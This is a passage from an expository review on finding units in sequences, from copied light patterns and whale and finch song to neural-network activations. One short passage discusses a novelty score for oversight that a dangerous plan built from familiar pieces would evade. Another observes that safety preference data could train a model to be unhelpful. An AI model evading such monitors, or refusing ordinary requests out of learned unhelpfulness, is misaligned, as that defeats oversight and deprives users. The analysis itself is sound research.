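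Unlike the dip rule, this method doesn't require the probability to rise again after a fall, so it can place two neighbouring boundaries if the probability keeps falling steeply. The first ratio needs four elements, so the method can't cut a sequence before the end of its third element.

To set the threshold, Arnon and Kirby calculated all the ratios in random sequences, which have no structure, and took the value below which the lowest 5% fell. This answers the question that Gambell and Yang raised about cutoffs for speech, since nobody needs to know any correct units to set it. But the method also cuts random material. A sequence of twelve lights has nine places where a cut is possible, so with 5% of those places cut, a set of 60 random sequences will contain about 27 boundaries. The evidence for structure therefore has to come from how the units differ from those in random material, since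 the method will find some units either way.

### Units that emerge from copying

The coloured lights came from an experiment modelled on the electronic toy Simon. Participants watched a sequence of red, green, yellow and blue flashes, then tried to repeat it by pressing buttons. The first person in each chain copied 60 random sequences of twelve flashes. The next person copied the first person's attempts, mistakes included, and so on for ten people. Arnon and Kirby analysed six such chains. The experiment was originally designed to test whether the sequences became easier to copy, not to produce units.

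The sequences became easier to copy and easier to segment. The units grew shorter, and the transitional probabilities inside them rose. The probabilities at the boundaries stayed low, but Arnon and Kirby point out that this follows from how they chose the boundaries and would be true even of the random starting sets, so only the rise inside the units counts as evidence.

The frequencies of the units also changed. In human languages, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third, a pattern known as *Zipf's law*. In the random starting sets, almost every unit occurred once. By the end of the chains, the most common units occurred five to ten times as often as the rarest, and the distribution had moved closer to Zipf's law. People also made fewer errors when copying sets with more uneven frequencies. Both errors and evenness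 tended to fall along the chains, so this correlation alone does not show that uneven frequencies made copying easier. Experiments with artificial languages give more direct support, since people segment speech better when some words are much more common than others.

Wolters, Kirby and Arnon (2025), in *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, repeated the experiment online with ten new chains and 30 sequences per person. They set the threshold at 0.41, based on 500 random sets, and found the same changes. Participants also pressed buttons faster when the next colour was more probable, so they were sensitive to the transitions. As in the studies of speech, this is not enough to show that they had stored the units as items.

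In these experiments, the researchers made the starting sequences themselves, which no study of wild animals can do. They knew the sequences contained no units, so any structure that appeared later must have come from people copying one another.

### Humpbacks and finches

If coherent parts and uneven frequencies make sequences easier to learn, both should appear wherever animals learn sequences from each other. Arnon, Kirby and colleagues tested this prediction in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (2025), using eight years of humpback recordings from New Caledonia. They cut the song where transitional probabilities dropped. This produced coherent subsequences, whose sounds predicted each other well, and their frequencies followed Zipf's law. The common subsequences also tended to be shorter, as common words are, according to *Whale song and human language share same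 structure* (2025), an announcement from the University of Auckland, a co-author's university.

The researchers then shuffled the sound elements 1,000 times. Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages* reports that the shuffled versions matched Zipf's law far less closely than the unshuffled song did. The journal posted an erratum to Arnon and colleagues' paper on 3 April 2025, and reports of the team's later work still cite the Zipfian distribution in whale song.

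That later work, published in 2026, applied the same method to a few hundred song samples from Bengalese finches, a domesticated songbird. Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* reports that the frequencies of the units again closely matched Zipf's law. The University of Edinburgh's *Birdsong shows patterns similar to human language* (2026) adds that the finches' common chunks of syllables were shorter than their rare ones.

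Kirby thinks these results distinguish species that learn their signals from those that inherit them genetically. Most animals that call, including dogs and frogs, seem not to learn their calls. If the method found equally Zipfian units in those calls, cultural learning would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Zipf's law is easy to satisfy

Zipf's law says that the frequency f of a word depends on its rank r in the list of most common words:

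f(r) = C / r^α

where C is a constant and α is close to 1. If both frequency and rank are plotted on logarithmic scales, the points lie on a straight line with slope −α. Arnon and Kirby measured how well a straight line fitted their colour units. This is a fairly lenient test. A line can be straight without having the right slope, and because the units are listed in order of frequency, the line can only go down.

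A more serious objection is that meaningless text can follow the law too. Suppose that a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, each with probability 1/27, and that we count whatever appears between two spaces as a word. The probability of any particular word of k letters is proportional to 1/27ᵏ. There are 26ᵏ different words of that length, and all the shorter words are more common, so the rank of a word of k letters is roughly 26ᵏ. Putting the two together gives a power law with

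α = log 27 / log 26 ≈ 1.01

which is almost exactly Zipf's law, although the monkey has no vocabulary. Its short words are also more common than its long ones.

The imitation is not perfect. *Errata of Statistical Universals of Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2021) compares monkey text with *Moby Dick*. The overall slopes look much alike, but a more careful estimate gives the monkey text an exponent of only 0.82, because it contains so many rare words. The details of the curve may therefore hold information that is missing from its general shape.

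The computational linguist Richard Futrell, who was not involved in the finch study, told Scientific American that "a million different things" can produce Zipf's law. Earthquake magnitudes, solar flares and city populations all follow it. He still thinks Kirby and his colleagues are gradually building a case for a connection with learning. That seems fair, because they predicted the pattern in whales and finches from a theory they had already tested on people, and a successful prediction supports a theory more than a pattern noticed afterwards would. But the prediction supports a claim about how songs change over generations, and is much weaker evidence that any particular stretch of song is a unit.

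The finding that common units are shorter adds little. Wolters and colleagues found the same tendency in their colour sequences, which nobody used to communicate, and it did not grow stronger along the chains. Some of it may arise because there are fewer possible short strings. Four colours can form 64 strings of three but 4,096 strings of six, so any given short string is much more likely to recur. Gilman, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Does Zipf’s law of abbreviation shape birdsong?*, note that researchers usually explain the tendency by the effort saved when common signals are short. Mason Youngblood found it in humpbacks and other whales in a separate study, and also explains it by savings in time and energy. None of these explanations depends on how the animals divide up their songs.

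### What shuffling rules out

A method that cuts at drops in probability might produce a Zipfian distribution from any material. To check for this, researchers compare the results with a *shuffled baseline*, which they get by running the same analysis on scrambled data.

The scrambled baseline is a useful test of Zipf's law only when researchers shuffle the smaller elements and then look for units again from scratch. Shuffling units that have already been found doesn't change how often each one occurs. For example, Tanaka-Ishii notes that shuffling the words of a novel leaves the exponent exactly the same.

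Used this way, the comparison with shuffled songs shows that the cutting method and the frequencies of the individual sounds are not enough to produce the result, so the order of the sounds must contribute something. This also answers the simplest version of the monkey objection, because a monkey typing at random, but using each sound as often as the whales do, would produce something like a shuffled song.

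Humpback whales repeat their phrases, so we already know that order matters in their songs. Shuffling destroys this repetition along with every other kind of order. A song that beats the shuffled baseline could therefore be made of stored units, or it could have some other regularity.

Other baselines can separate some of these possibilities. Researchers can leave the real song in order but place the same number of boundaries at random. If the resulting pieces are just as Zipfian, the pattern does not depend on placing boundaries at drops in probability. Researchers can also generate an artificial song by choosing each sound according to its probability given the previous two. This song has no stored units, but apart from chance variation it keeps all the probabilities that Arnon and Kirby's method uses. If the method divided it into much the same units as the real song, a table of transitions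 would explain the result as well as a vocabulary would. The phantom-word experiments raised the same problem about human listeners.

Researchers can also introduce or remove a Zipfian pattern before they count anything, when they decide which sounds are of the same type. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) cut 4.5 hours of English speech at the true word boundaries and had several algorithms sort the pieces into 8,372 groups, the true number of different words. The popular K-means algorithm, which favours groups of similar size, produced an almost flat distribution. An algorithm that linked pieces by their similarity came much closer to the true distribution, and scored 68 out of 100 for the quality of its groups, against 40 for K-means.

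Slabbert and colleagues could tell which distribution was right because they had transcripts. Whale researchers have no equivalent way to check whether they have sorted groans and moans correctly. If they chose the sorting that gives the most Zipfian result, they would be assuming what they are trying to test.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answer

We can sometimes say how accurate an analysis must be without knowing the correct answer. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026) make this argument about dependency parsing in *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*. Dependency parsing is a separate step that follows segmentation. It connects the elements of a sequence into a tree, much as a grammarian links a verb to its subject and object. A tree for n elements has n − 1 links.

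They begin with a parser that picks a tree at random. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of elements, and a tree links n − 1 of them. Any given pair therefore has a probability of

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n

of being linked in a random tree. On average, then, a random parser gets a proportion 2/n of the links right. For two elements it cannot be wrong, for three it gets two thirds, and for four it gets half. Any parser that does better than chance must exceed these figures, so they provide a lower bound on its accuracy. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues calculated the bound from the actual lengths of sequences in several species.

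| Sequences | Links a random parser gets right, sequences of two or more elements | The same, three or more elements |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee gestures | at least 84% | about 56% or more |
| Chimpanzee calls | 79% | 57% |
| Gelada calls | 51% | 41% |
| Human sentences of up to ten words | 28% | 28% |
| Human sentences of any length | 13% | 13% |

The chimpanzee figures are high because most chimpanzee sequences are very short and leave little room for error. Goriely and Buttery's untrained models scored better in languages with short words for a similar reason. The bound is valid, but a parser could be 84% accurate on gestures without having learned anything about them. The bound would also be of little help with long songs, since 2/n is only 2% for a sequence of 100 elements.

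The paper also sets out a procedure for an unfamiliar species. Researchers first check that earlier elements help predict later ones and that long sequences are rare. They then train a parser and check that the elements it links are more informative about each other than those linked by the same parser trained on shuffled sequences. If the parser passes this check, they use the random parser's score as a lower bound on its accuracy.

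The weak point is the step from the shuffled comparison to the bound, because a parser can find links that are statistically stronger than chance without finding more of the correct links. The calculation also assumes that every sequence has exactly one correct tree, which is the usual assumption for human sentences. If chimpanzee gestures have no such structure, the 84% figure is meaningless. Similarly, a bound on the number of correct boundaries in whale song would be meaningful only if the song had boundaries.

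### What the animals treat as a unit

The research team calls it "an open question" whether the whales themselves notice the units. Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language*, which announced the study, quotes Arnon as saying that the results raise the possibility that whales learn their songs by tracking transitional probabilities, as babies seem to do with speech. The recordings show that the songs contain these cues, but not that any whale uses them.

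The doubt extends to the sound elements the analysis starts from. *What Needs to be Known* (Moore, 2025) lists the facts needed to compare animal signals with speech, including which differences between sounds the listeners can hear and which matter to them. In the right situation, an English speaker understands a shouted "I do not know", a mumbled "dunno" and a short nasal grunt as the same reply. Someone who sorted these by sound alone would count three types, and every probability calculated from them would be wrong. Measuring which differences an animal can hear is hard, especially with an animal the size of a humpback.

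Songbirds are easier to study. *Pauses enhance chunk recognition in song element strings by zebra finches* describes how young nightingales learn "packages" of a few song types from a tutor and then combine these packages in their own songs. They tend to copy groups of songs that often occur together or have longer pauses around them. This is better evidence of units than any frequency distribution, because the bird moves the whole package to a new place. Similar evidence might exist in recordings of whales, whose songs change as they pass from one singer to another. If a subsequence found by the method repeatedly stayed intact while the material around it changed, that would suggest that whales treat it as a unit. Researchers can test causes directly in a neural network by altering its activity, but they mostly can't do this with whales.

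Even a unit that passed such tests might have no meaning. Ellen Garland, the whale-song expert on the team, told Scientific American that "whale song is not a language." A whole song clearly conveys something, but its wordlike parts do not seem to mean anything on their own, and whales do not recombine them to express new ideas. The closest human comparison may be music, which also follows Zipf's law. Listeners can remember a musical phrase and notice when it returns, although nobody could say what it stands for.

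## Cutting a network's hidden activity into recurring pieces

A neural network's activity is easier to record and alter than a whale's song, but it has no units like syllables or groans that researchers can count. Activations hardly ever repeat exactly, so researchers have to decide which ones count as the same state before they can measure how often one state follows another.

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) applied the psychology of chunking to this problem. They start from the *reflection hypothesis* that a well-trained network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data. If a string of letters recurs in the data, a matching pattern should recur in the network. They call such a pattern a *chunk* and propose three methods for finding chunks. Only one, discrete sequence chunking, joins neighbouring pieces as the speech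 methods do.

### Writing activity as symbols

Wu and colleagues tried discrete sequence chunking on small recurrent networks, which read one letter at a time and carry a hidden state from each letter to the next. The basic network had 12 hidden neurons. The method sorts each neuron's values separately into a few numbered clusters. It then replaces each value with the number of its nearest cluster, which turns the hidden state into a string of 12 digits. In a network trained on sequences in which ABCD appeared among long runs of E, the state at A was 221103343111 and the state at B was 213211131132.

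Once the network's activity is written as text, the method joins neighbouring strings that occur together more often than a set threshold into new units, rewrites the text with those units, and repeats this until nothing changes. Early rounds might join the states for A and B, and a later round might add the states for C and D, until one unit covers the whole path through ABCD. Programs that build the token vocabularies of language models work in much the same way. Unlike description length, this procedure requires someone to choose the frequency threshold.

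The researchers had written the training sequences themselves, so they could check their results against the correct letters. On new data, a look-up table from digit strings to letters identified every input correctly. The table has one string each for A, B, C and D, but a dozen for E. Wu and colleagues presume that the network uses some of these to keep track of the context in which an E occurs. If so, the network makes a distinction that the letters don't capture. However, several of the strings for E differ in only one or two digits and may be artifacts of the clustering.

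Wu and colleagues tested the role of context with sequences built from the words CDAB, AB and ABCD. CD predicts an E when it ends ABCD, but AB when it starts CDAB. Over ten runs, trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones, and the number of pieces in their activity was close to the number of words in the sequence. There were more distinct pieces than distinct words, which they concede could also come from the clustering.

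The researchers then replaced the network's hidden state with one from another point in the sequence, which they call *grafting*. The network normally predicts B after reading an A. When they grafted in the state for A, B or C and gave the network the next letter as input, it predicted C, D or E respectively. In a harder test, two identical networks learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then trained on a new word, ABCDLMN. Whenever one of them read the D, the researchers grafted in the state that normally arises at the K of JKLMN, which leads to L. This network predicted the new sequence better than the one without grafts. Changing the input letter instead of the hidden state did not help.

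These experiments show that the states cause the predictions. But each graft replaced the state at only one step, so none of them tested whether the network treats the whole path through ABCD as one item. The doubt about infants and *bidaku* therefore applies here too. The second experiment also supplied the right continuation at the one place where the network would otherwise have gone wrong.

Wu and colleagues ran this sequence merging only on small networks, explaining that clustering every neuron in a large model takes too much computation. The strings would also almost never repeat in a large model. With five clusters per neuron, 12 neurons allow about 244 million different strings, but a network that processes only a few distinct letters will still produce some of them repeatedly. A layer of Llama 3, the open language model from Meta that they studied next, has 4,096 neurons, and two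 occurrences of the same word would count as the same symbol only if all 4,096 digits matched.

### Averages for words that researchers choose

For large models they therefore offer *population averaging*, which needs labels. To find the chunk for "cheese", they record the activation at the last token of every "cheese" in a text, average these activations, and keep only the neurons that stay close to their average every time. If C is the set of neurons they keep, a new activation h belongs to the chunk when

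‖h_C − h̄_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h̄_C is the average over those neurons, d the total number of neurons, and Δ the largest deviation seen in the training text. They try 40 settings for how close is close enough and keep the one that best separates "cheese" from everything else. This is a probe in all but name.

The method works well as a probe. In Llama 3, it detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in every layer with few false alarms, and did better than the individual sparse-autoencoder features that responded most to those words. But the test was easy, because the training and test texts were both short essays in praise of cheesecake that share many phrases. Wu and colleagues also applied the method to the 100 most frequent English words, in Llama 3 and three models of other designs. It tended to do worse on prepositions than on words with a specific meaning. They suggest that a model may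 have several states for a preposition, depending on its context, and that averaging blurs them together.

The method can detect something more abstract than a word. The researchers used 20 short stories in which somebody goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts, and 13 that didn't follow this plot. The chunk they extracted at the ends of sentences appeared in new stories with the plot but not in new stories without it.

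They used these labelled chunks for the causal tests on Llama 3. Setting the relevant neurons to their average values for "cheese" at one point in a prompt made the model continue with text about cheese. Setting them to zero, which they call *freezing*, kept the model from producing the word even when it was a natural continuation of the prompt. The evidence is sample continuations for a few words, without success rates. Counting successes over many prompts would show how reliable the effect is, and comparing it with freezing the same number of random neurons would show how specific it is.

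### A dictionary that ignores order

*Unsupervised chunk discovery* is the method meant for finding what nobody has labelled. It learns a dictionary D of K entries, each of them a direction in activation space, by minimising

L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ)

where Xₘ is the activation for token m and M is the number of tokens. For each activation, the method finds the dictionary entry that points in the most similar direction, and training then moves the entries to make these best matches closer. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3 sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma* and fitted a separate dictionary for each layer, with 2,000 entries of 4,096 numbers each.

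The loss is a sum of per-token scores, so shuffling the tokens' activations before training would not change it. Each activation reflects the words before it, because the model computed it from them, but the method ignores the order of the activations. It sorts individual activations into groups without looking for boundaries or joining neighbours, so "chunk" means something different here than in the study of speech.

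The method works much like K-means, the clustering algorithm that gave Slabbert and colleagues an almost flat distribution of English words. Wu and colleagues similarly report that most dictionary entries are used for about the same number of tokens. Words in a novel are distributed far less evenly, so the evenness may come from the method. If so, the method would tend to split common concepts and lump rare ones together, which would make rare, strange concepts harder to find.

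The loss also has no penalty for dictionary size, whereas in a two-part code each entry would have to shorten the description of the data by more than its own length. (Other researchers have used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders.) The best dictionary of 8,000 entries can never fit worse than the best one of 500, so the loss cannot be used to determine how many units there are. When the researchers tried sizes in this range, larger dictionaries did not consistently reduce the loss, probably because training failed to make use of the extra entries. The fit was also loose. In the tenth layer, the similarity between an activation and its best entry was typically about 0.5, so the entry accounts for only a quarter of the activation's squared length. For very predictable tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of a text, the similarity was close to 1.

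To interpret the entries, Wu and colleagues looked for the one whose appearances correlated best with each part of speech. Some entries appeared almost only with one part of speech, and the correlations were strongest in the early layers. Since the researchers chose the best of 2,000 entries each time, some of the correlation must be due to chance, and repeating the analysis with scrambled grammatical labels would show how much. The result suggests that the dictionary reflects something about language. But parts of speech already have names, and an entry that stood for an unnamed concept would be among those that matched no part of speech, which the analysis did not examine. The grafting and freezing tests did not involve these entries either. The method has therefore found candidates in a large model, but no new concept.

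The dictionary makes sequence merging possible because it turns each activation into one of 2,000 symbols. One could write Llama 3's activity as a string of these symbols, merge frequent neighbours, and compare the result with a shuffled version. Wu and colleagues did not do this.

### Words that a model assembles from fragments

An earlier attempt used a clue that exists only inside a network. Tokens often don't match whole words. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, proposed that language models develop an *implicit vocabulary* of words, names and set phrases that they handle as single items.

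Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and the ones just before it from a single activation. For most tokens, this works fairly well in the early layers. At the last token of a name, however, accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. For example, the probes soon could not recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the activation at "Wars" in "Star Wars". The same happened at the end of ordinary words that consist of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues interpret this *erasure* as a sign that the model has replaced the fragments with a representation of the whole. The probes could also fail because the information has moved into a form that a linear probe cannot read, but accuracy falls where we would expect if their interpretation is right.

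They turned the effect into a score for any stretch of n tokens, from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ ±δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here t runs over the tokens in the stretch, and i takes the values −1 and −2. The quantity δ(t, i) is the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probe gives to the correct token at position t + i. The sign is plus if that token lies inside the stretch and minus if it lies outside. For example, "Calgary" consists of the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary". A fall in the probability of "Cal" or "g" raises the score of the whole word, while a fall for the tokens before "Cal" lowers it. The fall for "Cal" lowers the score of the incomplete stretch "g" + "ary", because "Cal" lies outside it. To divide a document, the algorithm scores every possible stretch, then repeatedly takes the highest-scoring one that does not overlap with those already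 taken, until it has covered the whole document.

The method extracted about 1,800 recurring sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were words or names made of several tokens. It found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. In another collection of documents, its highest-scoring items included "storm", "excursion" and a row of 72 equals signs. For Llama-3-8b, it extracted about 900 sequences from the same articles, and only 5% were words or names. Llama 3's vocabulary has four times as many tokens, so fewer words are split into several tokens. The Llama-3-8b sequences included longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

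The remaining 95% might contain units that no dictionary lists, or they might be mistakes. Feucht and colleagues say they have no reference that could settle this, and the method for whale song has the same limitation. They could have gone further than the whale researchers by transplanting a supposed item into another context, but they only listed the items.

If a model stores whole words, how a tokenizer splits them should matter little. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that models usually still understand a task when its text arrives in unusual tokens. The unusual tokens do alter the internal computation enough to lead to different correct solutions, especially in programming. This fits a model that recovers most words from their fragments, but not perfectly. The result doesn't show which items the model stores.

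### Subgoals from a controller that pays for information

Behaviour can also be divided into parts, each made of many small movements. For example, we would describe walking to a blue square as one action. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looked for such actions inside networks that had only learned to predict the next movement.

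They used two tasks. In the first, an agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid, avoiding walls and visiting coloured squares in a prescribed order. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot does much the same by controlling its eight joints. The researchers trained networks from scratch on recordings of what skilled agents perceived and did, without rewards or any mention of the agents' goals. In the grid task, a linear probe could still decode the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, with growing confidence as the agent moved.

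The probe needed labels. To do without them, the researchers froze the network and attached a second one, the *metacontroller*, which reads the activations halfway through the layers and adjusts them. A short code z determines the adjustment, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines when the code changes:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

When β is close to 0, the old code stays in force. When it is close to 1, a newly proposed code z̃ replaces it. Training minimises, summed over all time steps,

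−ln p(aₜ | o₁…ₜ, z₁…ₜ) + α · KL(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the surprisal of the agent's actual movement aₜ, given what it has perceived so far (o₁…ₜ) and the codes. The second measures how far the distribution of the proposed code, with mean μₜ and variance Σₜ, differs from standard random noise, and so how much information the code can carry. The weight α sets how heavily that information is penalized. A more detailed message makes the movements easier to predict but increases the second term, the same trade-off as in a two-part code.

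The formula doesn't penalise switching itself, but when β is 0 the proposed code has no effect, so it can be pure noise, which carries no penalty. The total penalty is therefore lowest when a code is sent as the agent's aim changes and kept until the aim changes again. This is probably why the trained switch stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to 1 when the agent took up a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting segmentation "essentially perfect", even for the robot, whose movements are continuous. The codes also had stable meanings. One that meant "go to blue" still worked when the squares were in different places.

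The switches matched the subgoals over a wide range of values for α, but only when the original network stayed frozen. When the researchers trained the two networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning. Training had still minimised the objective, so a good score did not guarantee the right units, as in Goldwater's work on speech.

Kobayashi and colleagues explain the difference by plotting prediction error against the amount of information in the codes. With a frozen network, the curve has a jump where a little more information greatly improves the predictions, and at that point the switches line up with the subgoals. With joint training, the jump disappears. They conclude that the frozen network already contained a representation of the subgoals that the metacontroller could use. Anyone who wants to understand an existing model would leave it frozen anyway.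 Researchers can also see the jump without labels, so in principle it could help them set α for a network whose subgoals they do not know.

These units also helped the grid agent learn a harder task, with twelve colours in a row, twice as many as in the training recordings. The original network, which chose one movement at a time, had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the task, too small for ordinary reinforcement learning to make progress. Reinforcement learning reached a high success rate when it chose among the metacontroller's codes instead, but it failed when it had to choose a new code at every step.

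Of the attempts described here, the one by Kobayashi and colleagues comes closest to the segmentation of speech. It finds boundaries in time from a network's activations without labels, compares them with a gold standard, and shows that the pieces have an effect. But the researchers built the subgoals into the tasks, so every unit it found already had a name. While learning where to switch, the metacontroller also had access to the whole recording, including later activity. The networks were small, and the tasks divide into parts much more cleanly than a conversation does. The researchers leave language models to future work.

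### Cutting sensor data where a forecaster is surprised

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) combines surprisal with an unlabelled vocabulary. Its system, ConceptTime, classifies recordings from sensors, such as a phone's motion sensors or electrodes that measure brain activity. It segments the sensor data, not a model's hidden activations. The method includes a neural network but uses only its forecasts.

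At each moment the forecaster predicts the next value as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For a single sensor channel, the surprise at the actual value x is

s = ½ [ln σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²]

An error of 2 gives a surprise of 2 if the forecaster predicted a standard deviation of 1, but about 7.3 if it predicted 0.5, because an error that large is less likely under the narrower forecast. ConceptTime divides a recording into a fixed number of pieces, each between 8 and 40 time steps long, by choosing the boundaries with the greatest total surprise. It therefore divides a recording in which nothing happens into as many pieces as any other. The researchers chose the number of pieces by how well the system classified labelled recordings, so the segmentation depends partly on labels.

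The system then describes each piece by the forecast values, their uncertainty, what the forecast errors looked like and when they peaked. It sorts these descriptions into 8, 16 or 32 groups, which Abeywickrama and colleagues call concepts. Two identical flat stretches can belong to different concepts if one follows a quiet period and the other follows a spike, because only the first would be expected. Nobody names the concepts in advance. In the epilepsy recordings, one concept was typical of seizures and another of their absence, but people still had to look at examples to work out what each one was.

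On a dataset of human activities, the system reached 87.7% accuracy when it described pieces by the forecaster's expected values and variances, and 42.7% when it described them by their raw shape. Both versions used the same pieces and the same number of concepts, so the 45-point difference comes from how the system described the pieces. Replacing surprise with another boundary signal from the same forecaster changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points on any of three datasets. Cutting the data into equal-length pieces instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on human activities and 2.9 on epilepsy. Adaptive cutting therefore helps classification, and the choice of boundary signal hardly matters, though classification accuracy doesn't measure whether the boundaries are correct.

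The idea most relevant to oversight is a score for inputs that the vocabulary cannot describe:

F = exp(−(1/Kτ) Σⱼ dⱼ)

where K is the number of pieces, dⱼ the distance from piece j to the nearest concept, and τ a typical distance. F is close to 1 when every piece resembles a known concept and falls towards 0 when some resemble none. The researchers added noise to recordings and asked how often an altered one would score worse than an unaltered one. The answer was 86% for mild noise and 99% for strong noise, while the classifier's own confidence did little better than chance. A similar score for a language model could warn staff that its activity had left the range their dictionary covers, even if they had no word for what was happening. Random noise is a crude kind of novelty, though, and a dangerous plan composed entirely of familiar pieces would not lower the score at all.

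### Order in the activations of large models

The usual methods for analyzing large language models ignore token order. A sparse autoencoder scores each token's activation separately, as unsupervised chunk discovery does, so shuffling the activations would not change its loss. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this suits the data poorly. In the models examined, the activations for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

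They propose to split each activation into a part that one can predict from earlier activations and a part that is new:

xₜ = x_predictable,ₜ + x_novel,ₜ

The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part. This applies the idea behind surprisal to activations instead of tokens. Tests on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, used 50 synthetic stories made up of distinct events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event. Ordinary sparse autoencoders showed little of this pattern and mostly grouped tokens by the word they belonged to. The predictable part also reflected the correct reading of "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Here too, the evidence is that the results match divisions people had already made.

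Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead reward a fifth of the features for staying steady from one token to the next. They joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features changed at the joins, although some carried on into the next passage. Steadiness is expected because the training rewards it. The points where the features change are more informative, although joins this abrupt make the test easy.

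Anthropic had assembled a collection of human preferences for safety training. In it, some of the steadier features, those for formal language and quotations, were more active in the responses that people had rejected. Inspection showed that the rejected responses were often longer and complied with a harmful request, while the preferred ones were often short and irrelevant. A model trained on these choices might learn to be unhelpful rather than safe. Nobody had been looking for this pattern, though it could be described in ordinary words.

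Other recent studies do look for boundaries, but mostly in a model's output. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model's uncertainty about its next token with a classical method for detecting sudden changes, and finds that the model shifts abruptly from exploring to settling on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) divides written reasoning where the estimated chance of a correct answer jumps. It sets the penalty for each boundary on simulated data without jumps, so that it almost never cuts where nothing has changed. This safeguard is stricter than the 5% threshold that Arnon and Kirby used for coloured lights, and one could apply it to activations just as well.

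Studies that do use activations tend to take the boundaries from another source. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studies models that move from one category to another while listing items. Activations predicted these moves well above chance, even one token ahead, but the researchers had already marked where the moves were. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fits a regime-switching system to the activations of eight language models, some with about 70 billion parameters. It tracks activations from sentence to sentence, so punctuation has already divided the text. Merging and surprisal, the criteria that work for speech, have barely been tried on the activations of large models.

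Surprisal at the next token would be a poor substitute for measuring a language model's activations, because the activations can turn in a new direction even at a predictable word. A method that cut the activity only at surprising words would miss these turns. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, drew a straight line through GPT-2's activations for the last three words, extended it by one step, and measured how far the next activation landed from that point. Across about 10,000 words of stories, this distance had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.044). People read slightly more slowly at words where the distance was larger, even after Barenholtz took surprisal into account, so the measure seems to capture something about language as well as about GPT-2. He used it to predict reading times and did not try to cut the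 activity into units.

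## Choosing a dictionary of features by description length

Sparsity alone is a poor guide to how many features a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should hold. A larger dictionary can usually describe each activation with fewer active features, so anyone who wants only sparsity will keep enlarging it. Description length penalizes this growth, because identifying one feature takes more bits in a larger dictionary.

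### A sparse autoencoder as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine that we want to send a language model's activations to a friend. We send the dictionary once. After that, for each activation, we send only which features are active and how strongly, and the friend rebuilds the activation from them. This is a two-part code, with features in place of words. The cost of each activation is at most about

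L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B the number of bits for the strength of each one, and D the number of features in the dictionary. It takes log₂ D bits to say which of D features is active and B more to give its strength. Inactive features cost nothing, so we multiply the sum by L₀. The result is an upper bound because a better code would give frequent features shorter names. It would also save bits by ignoring the order of the features, which doesn't matter to the friend.

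A publicly available sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at each token. With 14.6 bits to identify each active feature and 7 bits for its strength, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. A raw GPT-2 activation has 768 numbers, so sending it directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. Raw activations can be negative, and an eighth bit for the sign would bring this to 6,144. The comparison slightly favors the sparse autoencoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because its reconstructions capture only 93% of the variation in the activations.

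At the other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible input, so only one entry is active at a time. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the sparse autoencoder's training texts were 128 tokens long, which allows 50,257¹²⁸ different texts. Naming one of them takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds the 7 bits, so the correct total is 2,006. The sparse autoencoder still has the shortest code after this correction, but the giant dictionary's code is now much shorter than that of the raw activations, not much longer as in the paper.

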